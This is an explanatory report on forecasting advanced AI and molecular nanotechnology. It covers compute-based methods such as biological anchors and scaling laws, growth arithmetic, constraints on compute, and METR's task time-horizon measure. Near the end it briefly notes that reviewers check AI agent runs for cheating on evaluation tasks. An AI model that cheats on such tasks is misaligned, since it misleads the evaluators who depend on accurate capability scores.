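# Forecasting when advanced AI and molecular nanotechnology will transform the world: compute trends and the pace of adoption

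## What is being dated, and the terms needed

Since the 1980s, forecasters have tried to put dates on two technologies that could change human life about as much as the industrial revolution did. One is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), software able to do most of the mental work that people now do. The other is molecular nanotechnology, machinery that would build products by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions. AI has since become a large industry, while molecular nanotechnology remains mostly a proposal. Forecasts for both differ by decades, in good part because forecasters choose to measure different things.

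One approach starts from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The forecaster estimates how much compute an AI would need to match human work, then uses the growth in supply to project when that much will be available. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil worked this way, using the estimated processing speed of the human brain as the requirement, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its *AI 2027* scenario. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* makes a broader argument of the same kind. It treats compute as the most important driver of AI progress and arrives at a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

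The rival approach starts from how long earlier technologies took to change the economy. Electricity, computers and the internet all worked for years before they did so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, take this approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". In their newsletter of the same name, they write that the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls people with roughly this view "economic skeptics". They hold a range of views on when the technology will work, but put economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

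People who expect rapid change know this history too, but they think sufficiently capable AI would break the pattern. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes their position as a chain of claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far beyond any human expert, and those systems will then remake the world within a few years, whereas electricity took decades. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the last, so it matters which claim a given date refers to.

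### Four events, four dates

"When will advanced AI arrive?" can refer to at least four different events. The capability date is when a capability exists in a laboratory, the product date is when someone sells it in a product, the use date is when people use it widely, and the effect date is when it changes economic growth or daily life. In an example from a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, a developer creates a new language model, another company builds it into a better tool for legal research, and law firms then adopt the tool in large numbers. The example can be extended to an effect date, when legal advice becomes noticeably cheaper, the profession shrinks, or the gain grows large enough to show in national statistics.

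The gaps between them vary widely. A product can follow a capability within weeks, but wide use may not produce the expected effect soon, or at all. Software is the clearest recent case. Narayanan observed in 2026 that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies still need their engineers, ship new versions only moderately faster, and have not clearly made better software for their users. A forecast from a few years earlier that programming would be automated by now could be judged right or wrong, depending on which event it referred to.

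Forecasters can agree on the earliest of these dates and still differ by decades on the last. In 2025 three of the *AI 2027* forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, met with Narayanan and Kapoor to find out where they differed about the near future, and they published the result in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that the leading developers were then reporting. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect that humans will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

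Slow adoption accounts for only part of that gap. Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmarks are poor measures of the underlying work, so they don't take a perfect score to establish that the AI could do the job. And they doubt that a laboratory could produce AI equal to top humans without long feedback from real use. The two camps therefore agree on when AI will reach a given test result, but disagree about how much capability that result implies. Both would still expect the consequences to be far from normal if AI that could do virtually everything top humans do were somehow in use within ten years.

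### What each milestone dates

The broadest term is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Taken literally, this definition sets an effect date, but many forecasters who use the term are estimating when someone could build an AI *capable* of such an effect. That is a capability date, and it may fall much earlier. The definition also specifies the size of the change but not its speed. In the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

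Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. An AGI forecast gives a date for a capability, but that capability is loosely defined. Epoch AI notes that definitions like "everything a human can do" leave unclear whether the system must beat every human, the top tenth or the average person. It also notes that a collection of narrow programs might transform the economy before any single general system existed, in which case the AGI date would come too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could be sure AGI had been built, even after the fact.

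Some forecasters have responded with tighter definitions. The best-known survey wordings come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which polled 2,778 researchers. The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with milestones defined by what an AI company would choose to do without.

| Milestone | Definition | What it dates |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Capability, at a competitive cost |
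| Full automation of labor | For any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability, at a competitive cost |
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | Capability, judged inside one company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Capability, judged inside one company |
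| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |

None of these milestones requires anyone outside the developer to use the system. For high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts explicitly told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Full automation of labor, despite its name, is also defined only by what machines people *could* build. Respondents nevertheless put it at 2116, 69 years after their date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence. An economic skeptic could accept an early date for every milestone in the table without changing a forecast for growth.

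The company milestones are more demanding than their names suggest. A firm whose AI writes all of its code has not reached the automated coder milestone if engineers must still decide what to ask for and catch mistakes. The AI Futures Project's formal definition requires the AIs, working alone on 5% of the company's compute, to match the output of the whole human coding staff working without AI. The superhuman AI researcher also needs "research taste", which is skill in choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. To meet the group's test for TED-AI, a system given a large technology company's resources and three months of preparation must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely.

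Forecasters disagree about how far apart these milestones are. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from the first to the second. The new evidence behind the forecast concerned AI speeding up AI research, but people who expect slower progress had usually pointed to other obstacles, such as the difficulty of collecting data in fields outside AI research. On that view, knowing when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive would not settle when TED-AI will.

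### Why nanotechnology appears in the same forecasts

This report covers molecular nanotechnology, which differs from the nanotechnology already used in industry. The existing industry makes materials and devices with features of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as computer chips, coatings, and the fatty particles that carry some vaccines into cells. Manufacturers etch, deposit and mix materials, or let molecules assemble themselves, and they control the outcome for vast numbers of atoms at once. Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, would use machinery to hold the reacting parts and bring them together at a chosen spot, so that the designer decides which atom bonds where. This process is called mechanosynthesis. Growth in chip sales or nanomaterial patents is evidence about the existing industry, but only weak evidence of when this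 positional machinery might work.

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced molecular assemblers to a wide public, also brought AI and molecular nanotechnology into a shared literature. Drexler devoted a chapter to thinking machines and argued that each technology would advance the other. Assemblers could build far smaller and faster computers to run better AI, and AI could do much of the engineering needed to design molecular machines. The mathematician I. J. Good had earlier described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster as it gets smarter. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made this central to what he called the Singularity, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. Smith (2026) recounts both ideas in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Kurzweil's 2005 book on the Singularity then combined computing,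 biotechnology and nanotechnology in a single account of accelerating change. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reprints his original review of the book and finds that it anticipated nearly all the claims now in circulation. *AI 2027* still links the two technologies, listing nanofactories among the things that superhuman AI might bring within the decade.

If a forecaster expects nanotechnology *because* AI will design it, the nanotechnology date is the AI date plus the time needed for laboratory work and building factories, so any error in the AI date carries over. A forecast based on chemists' own progress would avoid this problem but would need evidence of that progress. The four events apply to both kinds of forecast. A single device that builds one molecule to order would set a capability date, and factories that make ordinary goods this way would come later.

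### The arithmetic of growth

Most compute forecasts, and many others, assume exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If the quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, after t years it is N₀ × 2^(t/T). If it multiplies by g each year, its doubling time is log 2 ÷ log g years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings.

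A deliberately crude forecast from the AI Futures Project extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which the group put at about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year. Reaching $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, would take a 5,000-fold increase, which is 3.7 orders of magnitude or 12.3 doublings. At 4.1-fold a year, revenue doubles every 5.9 months, so it would reach $100 trillion in about six years, around the end of 2031. The group gives this forecast only modest weight because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

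The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate than to the target. If the target were ten times lower, revenue would reach it only 1.6 years sooner. If growth slowed to a doubling every year, revenue would take 12.3 years to reach the original target, arriving in 2038. The same holds for compute, which is why forecasters can be very unsure how much compute human-level AI needs and still produce fairly narrow ranges of years, as long as they trust the trend to continue.

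Some trends may grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor, the total time approaches 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so on paper the quantity becomes infinite within three and a half years. No real quantity does that, but exponential and superexponential curves can still give very different dates over the range that matters. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticizes the AI Futures Project's model as too sensitive to this difference, because the parameter that sets whether successive doublings get easier can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

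### Medians and ranges

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years instead of naming one. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. Epoch AI's 47% before 2043, for example, puts its median a little after 2043. In December 2025 Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart and the last two more than fifty, so quoting only the 2032 median would hide how late Lifland thought it might arrive. Lopsided ranges like this are common because an event that has not happened yet can come only a little before the median but long after it, and the final 10% also includes the chance that it never happens.

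Probabilities by year also imply how a forecaster should update if the event hasn't happened by a given date. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, a co-author at the AI Futures Project, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which leaves 20% for the five years between. If January 2030 came without an automated coder, 40% of the original probability would remain, and half of that would fall in those five years. Other things equal, Halstead should then lower his probability for January 2035 from 80% to 50%.

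"Median" has another meaning when it describes a group. In the *Common Ground* essay, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, so the median of the three is 2033. That figure reflects the spread of their opinions but not how unsure each of them is. For its much larger group, AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year at which the average reaches 50%. The 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues give for TED-AI is instead a range of probabilities for a single deadline.

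Many published dates are also conditional. AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The AI Futures Project has stated since August 2026 that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it. An unconditional forecast based on the project's dates would have to account for the chance and likely length of such a slowdown. This would push the median later, by an amount that cannot be estimated from compute trends or the history of adoption.

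## Getting a date from the growth of training compute

A compute forecast compares a requirement with a supply. The requirement is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that make up compute, that it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of some base year. The supply is what a developer can afford, and in each later year it has three factors:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

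The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result since the base year. A developer who spends $1 billion at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar gets 10²⁷ FLOP. If the algorithmic gain is 100, the run is equivalent to 10²⁹ FLOP at base-year efficiency, which is the figure to compare with the requirement.

Nobody knows to within several orders of magnitude how much training compute transformative AI would require, so the forecaster spreads probability over a range of values. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the compute available that year would be enough. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance that 10³¹ FLOP would be enough, and expects that much to be available in 2030, the forecast is 30% by 2030. Strictly, the forecast is for when someone could afford the training run. Building the system takes longer, and any effect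 on the economy comes later still.

### From brain hardware to training runs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that human-level AI would need a computer as fast as the brain, which he put at about 10¹³ operations per second, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used a figure of about 10¹⁶ and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure in the early 2000s, but no human-level AI followed. A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and in modern machine learning, producing that program through training takes far more computation than running it for a while.

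*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) instead based its forecast on the compute needed to train transformative AI. Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as a system that would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. She made six estimates of the compute needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, each starting from a quantity in biology, and gave each of these "anchors" a weight.

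Three of the six, the neural network anchors, carry most of the weight. They share a formula:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second) × (seconds per data point) × (number of data points)

For the first term, Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and multiplied it by ten because she thought 2020 designs were less efficient than nature's. A model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The amount of data needed has been observed to grow roughly as the 0.8 power of the parameter count, which gives a median of about 22 trillion data points.

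The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must act before it gets a useful signal about how well it did. A model predicting the next word gets a signal within about a second, while a model learning a profession might get one only after a year. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the product is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 10³¹ FLOP. A horizon of a year raises it by several orders of magnitude.

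Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought feedback after a short time would be enough for work such as answering customer calls. But a model might also need to learn new skills over months, as people do, and evolution selected for that ability with feedback that took a generation. If training needs a mixture of horizons, the average depends heavily on how well short-horizon skills carry over to longer ones. In one of her sketches, a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest-horizon behaviour, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2.

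| Anchor | Where the requirement comes from | Median FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's calculation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Model somewhat larger than a brain, feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Same speed, but as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
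| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar had used in 2019. Cotra raised it a thousandfold because machine learning needs so much data. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. Much of the resulting range was still within reach of large companies, and none had built anything transformative, so she cut off the low end, which moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

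The evolution anchor is at the other extreme. It assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10⁴ FLOP per second. Cotra expected engineers to need less compute than evolution, because they could use smaller populations and cleaner tests of fitness. She gave a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor's compute would not be enough, and she counted that case as no transformative AI this century.

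### Cotra's dates and her revision of them

Cotra then compared this distribution with her projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander 2022) gives the resulting chance of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These results were sensitive to the inputs. A table in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 18% on her best guesses, 2% on conservative guesses and 45% on aggressive ones, with a median of 2090 on the conservative guesses.

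Two years later her personal median had moved to about 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Part of the shift came from requiring less of the model. In 2020 she had required it to do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because a tenfold speed-up there would fit the next ten years of work into one. This milestone needs a smaller model, and it also makes the short horizon more plausible, since programmers get quick feedback on code.

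Cotra also found that her starting figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. At the growth rates she had assumed, correcting that error alone would make the forecast date almost two years earlier. She was also surprised at how few commercial uses language models had found by then, which suggested a later date.

### Taking the requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" of 2023 uses scaling laws instead of biology. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's training compute to its error in predicting text. Some of that error is unavoidable because human writing is partly unpredictable. The remainder, d, measures how far the model's predictions are from the real distribution of text. An ideal judge reading a passage gains on average d units of evidence per token (a word or part of one) about whether a human or the model wrote it.

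Odds of 20 to 1 take about 3 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 20), so the judge needs roughly 3 ÷ d tokens. If d is 0.01, that is 300 tokens. For the language model to pass the judge's test on a text ten times longer, d must fall tenfold. Because d falls only as roughly the 0.15 power of compute, this takes several million times more compute. Human judges do worse than ideal ones, so the forecasting model multiplies the number of tokens an ideal judge needs by a "slowdown" factor.

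Going from text to work requires assuming that "indistinguishability implies competence". If nobody can tell an AI's mathematics papers from those of mathematicians, the AI must be about as good at mathematics as they are. On that basis, Matthew Barnett, who wrote up the approach for Epoch AI, thought that fewer than about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms would probably train a model to match human writing over texts longer than a scientific paper. He treated this as a soft upper bound, since something other than imitation might need less compute.

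Barnett's distribution for the training compute required was centred near 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. He gave an 18% chance of transformation by 2030, 34% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 78% by 2100, allowing for delays from regulation. He dated transformation by its effects, mainly the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%, though a similar jump in energy use or a fall in the human population below one billion would also count. The most likely year was 2029, sixteen years before the median.

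Developers have since relied less on imitation. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) infers from GPT-5 that OpenAI saw weaker returns from further training on text prediction than from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A model can improve this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Epoch's bound may still hold, but it is now less useful for predicting when a developer will build advanced AI.

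### Growth since 2020 and the sums redone

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's forecast with Epoch's measurements and near-term projections. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured figure was 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to nearly three orders of magnitude. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close. Most of the error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she assumed.

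Her main source for algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper on image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected researchers to make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. Without that adjustment, her rate would have been about 1.7-fold a year, still far below 3-fold. According to Alexander, later research found that progress can be ten times slower on easy tasks than on hard ones, which have more room for improvement.

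A gap of G orders of magnitude in effective compute closes in G ÷ log₁₀(annual growth factor) years. Suppose the gap is eight orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, or 1.13 orders of magnitude, and the gap closes in 7.1 years. If growth in training compute falls to 2-fold a year, effective compute grows 6-fold a year and the gap closes in 10.3 years.

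The latest rates change this only a little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models is growing 5-fold a year. If algorithms still improve 3-fold a year, the gap closes in 6.8 years. The dashboard also reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, the gap would take 9.1 years to close.

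The algorithmic rate is less certain than either of these. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines it as the gain in capability per unit of compute from better algorithms, data and training techniques, which makes it hard to isolate. *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki page, quotes an Epoch estimate that the rate for language models is a doubling every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. If compute grows 5-fold a year, the gap closes in 5.6 years at the fast end of that interval and 8.4 years at the slow end.

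Some estimates are much higher. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* measures how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after someone has first reached it. Followers can copy methods and learn from the leader's outputs, so this rate shouldn't be used without adjustment in calculations about the frontier.

These growth rates can be used to work out new dates for meeting the old requirements. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's list is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After five years of algorithmic gains of 3-fold a year, that is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. The table projects supply from there at two alternative rates, 15-fold a year and 7.5-fold a year. The lower rate is what growth would be if training compute had grown only as fast as chip sales.

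| Requirement (median or central value) | Gap in mid-2025, orders of magnitude | Crossed at 15-fold a year | Crossed at 7.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1.9 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Barnett's central estimate | 4.4 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Genome | 4.4 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 5.4 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Epoch's soft upper bound | 6.9 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Long horizon | 8.9 | 2033 | 2035 |
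| Evolution | 11.9 | 2035 | 2039 |

These years assume that both kinds of growth continue without a break, which becomes harder to believe towards the bottom of the table. Estimates of the required compute that differ by ten orders of magnitude give dates only eight to twelve years apart. The table omits the lifetime anchor because supply had already passed its median by mid-2025. World economic growth has not jumped to 20–30%, so either that anchor was too low, as Cotra suspected, or there was enough compute but the methods were inadequate.

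Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which adds AI's contribution to AI research, gives a similar date when recalculated. Its median was originally 2043, but Alexander reports that it gave 2030 when John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into it in 2025. The AI Futures Project still uses the effective-compute scale but no longer uses the biological comparisons. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) bases the requirement for an automated coder on the length of the tasks AI can complete.

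### Do the anchors measure anything?

The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that the compute used by a brain, or by evolution, has no causal connection to the compute needed by an AI built in another way. In his view, that requirement depends on what researchers know how to do, and he expected some new method to make the old calculations irrelevant well before 2050.

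Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was about assumptions the report did not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended using the anchors for a looser purpose, to set limits on the date. If developers will be able to afford even the extreme compute requirements this century, someone who expects AI to take much longer has to explain why that much compute would not be enough. This argument holds even if there is considerable doubt about any single anchor, but it gives little help in choosing between 2030 and 2050.

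Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come from more compute and steadily better algorithms, and Yudkowsky with expecting AI sooner than she did. He thinks no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees, citing test-time compute, which means letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. A commenter on the essay replied that test-time compute had added roughly two years of progress and soon costs more than hiring people. Even if the commenter is right, training compute alone has become a poorer guide to capability than it was in 2020.

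The same essay objects that tiny worms account for over 90% of the evolution anchor's total, though their nervous activity has no evident bearing on how humans evolved. A rough estimate can survive a few factor-of-two errors, because they partly cancel, but not a step that measures the wrong thing. Alexander replies that the high and low anchors offset each other, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. That defends the median, but it also means the other anchors supplied very little of the evidence for it.

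In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft of the report in 2020, had already objected to how it combines its anchors. He referred to the Bayesian rule for combining two estimates of the same quantity, which gives more weight to the more precise estimate and produces a range narrower than either. Cotra's weighted mixture instead keeps the full range of all six anchors. The mixture makes sense if at most one anchor is right and nobody knows which, but then the weights are personal judgements, as Cotra acknowledged.

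Cotra's horizon is the delay before a model gets feedback in training, not the length of task that the finished model can manage. AI now completes tasks of an hour or more, but this doesn't rule out the anchor based on seconds, as Alexander thinks it does. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word and can do an hour's work is closer to supporting the short-horizon anchor than to refuting it.

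### Uncertainty in the growth rates

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) argues that Cotra's final distribution was too narrow. She had spread the compute requirement over more than twenty orders of magnitude but used a single best guess for each growth rate. Barnett argued that with realistic ranges for growth in hardware, algorithms and spending, the distribution would hardly improve on the vague view of "10 to 100 years" that he had held before.

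The arithmetic supports him. The medium-horizon median is eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute would reach that level in about 2040 growing at Cotra's constant 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2031 growing at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median date was later than 2040, partly because she put 35% of her probability on larger requirements. A forecaster who had allowed for both rates in 2020 would have given early dates much more weight. Alexander notes that Cotra's model put less than 10% probability on dates as early as the median forecast common in 2026.

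Barnett expected the correction to push the date later, because he thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic. Cotra forecast that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years for half a century, but over the previous decade it had doubled closer to every 3.5 years. A commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that added uncertainty also makes early dates more likely, and that specialised AI chips might improve faster than computing in general. So far, the reasons to expect an earlier date have mattered more. The two hardware rates differ by about 0.03 orders of magnitude a year, while the error on algorithms was about 0.36, roughly ten times as large, and correcting it moves the date earlier.

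The doubts about hardware are stronger for the far future. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model rested mostly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running growth in transistors per chip, would continue. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, an engineer added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. At those rates, a leading factory, which cost $17 billion in 2020, would cost as much as the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Others answered that each factory also produces more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. These doubts matter a great deal if the requirement is 10⁴¹ FLOP and algorithms improve slowly, but much less if supply crosses the requirement in the early 2030s.

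### What could slow the growth

Training compute cannot go on growing at twice the rate of chip output. To sustain that growth, developers must train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach that limit in about 2027. If training compute then kept growing 5-fold a year while chip output grew 2.5-fold, almost all of the difference would have to come from a rising share of chips. A developer starting with 10% of new capacity would need 80% three years later.

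An earlier breakdown, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, estimates that the computing power behind frontier training runs grows about 2.4-fold a year. Including the growth in run length raises this to 3.4-fold, well below the headline rate of 5-fold. The two estimates draw on different sets of models. At the lower rate, a gap of eight orders of magnitude takes about 8 years to close, or 9.3 once runs stop getting longer.

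Money will soon be a bigger obstacle to the growth of training compute than it is today. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI. In 2022 Cotra expected developers to spend tens of billions on training by the 2040s or 2050s. Anthropic is already spending about $40 billion a year, though that includes the cost of serving customers. If this spending kept growing 4-fold a year, it would pass $1 trillion around the start of 2029.

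That is about what the whole industry now invests each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, and notes that the top developers' compute can grow faster than the industry's only while others still hold most of the chips. Once the top developers hold a much larger share, which could happen within a few years, their growth will depend on total chip production. If FLOP per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, sustaining the 2.5-fold annual growth in chip output requires spending to grow about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, spending would rise from $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the world economy, in under four years. Investors would probably pay for that only if AI was already producing very large returns.

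Chip production has not kept up with demand, even at this level of investment. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the 2.5-fold rate began in 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. *Compute & Hardware* reports that the tightest constraints are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and that silicon wafers are less limiting. Packaging lines and memory plants can expand, but Epoch AI noted in 2023 that a typical chip factory takes about three years to build. Output in 2029 therefore depends largely on factories that companies are starting now.

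The same wiki page cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world's total, with their use growing 15% a year. That growth rate is hard to reconcile with chip sales. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year on 15% more electricity, the computing done per unit of electricity must more than double every year. For a time, AI could use electricity that now goes to other computing. After that, either chip efficiency must improve much faster, data centres must use far more electricity than the agency projected, or the growth in computing must slow.

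Redwood Research judged in 2025 that compute scaling would probably begin to slow in about four years. Algorithmic progress might slow with it. Epoch AI suggests that much of that progress comes from large experiments or from ideas that only work at scale, and both need compute. If present rates last until late 2029, and compute then grows 2.5-fold a year while algorithms improve 2-fold a year, a developer eight orders of magnitude short at the end of 2026 would close the gap in about 2036 instead of 2033.

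## Getting a date from measured AI performance

A compute forecast depends on how much compute advanced AI requires, which nobody can observe until someone has built it. Many forecasters now extrapolate from measured AI performance instead. Performance also reflects progress from any source, including reinforcement learning and longer thinking, which training compute captures poorly.

Ordinary benchmarks are hard to extrapolate because scores cannot pass 100%, and a test difficult enough for the models of 2026 would have given every model of 2020 a zero. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed a scale that could measure both. It ranked tasks by how long skilled people take to do them, and rated each AI by the length of task it could complete.

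### How METR builds a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first times people on each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent (a model with tools and software that let it work through many steps) then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

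METR next fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H ÷ t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p reaches 80%.

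The two readings can be far apart. In the forum post *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those figures make b about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a factor of about 1.8. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be roughly half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

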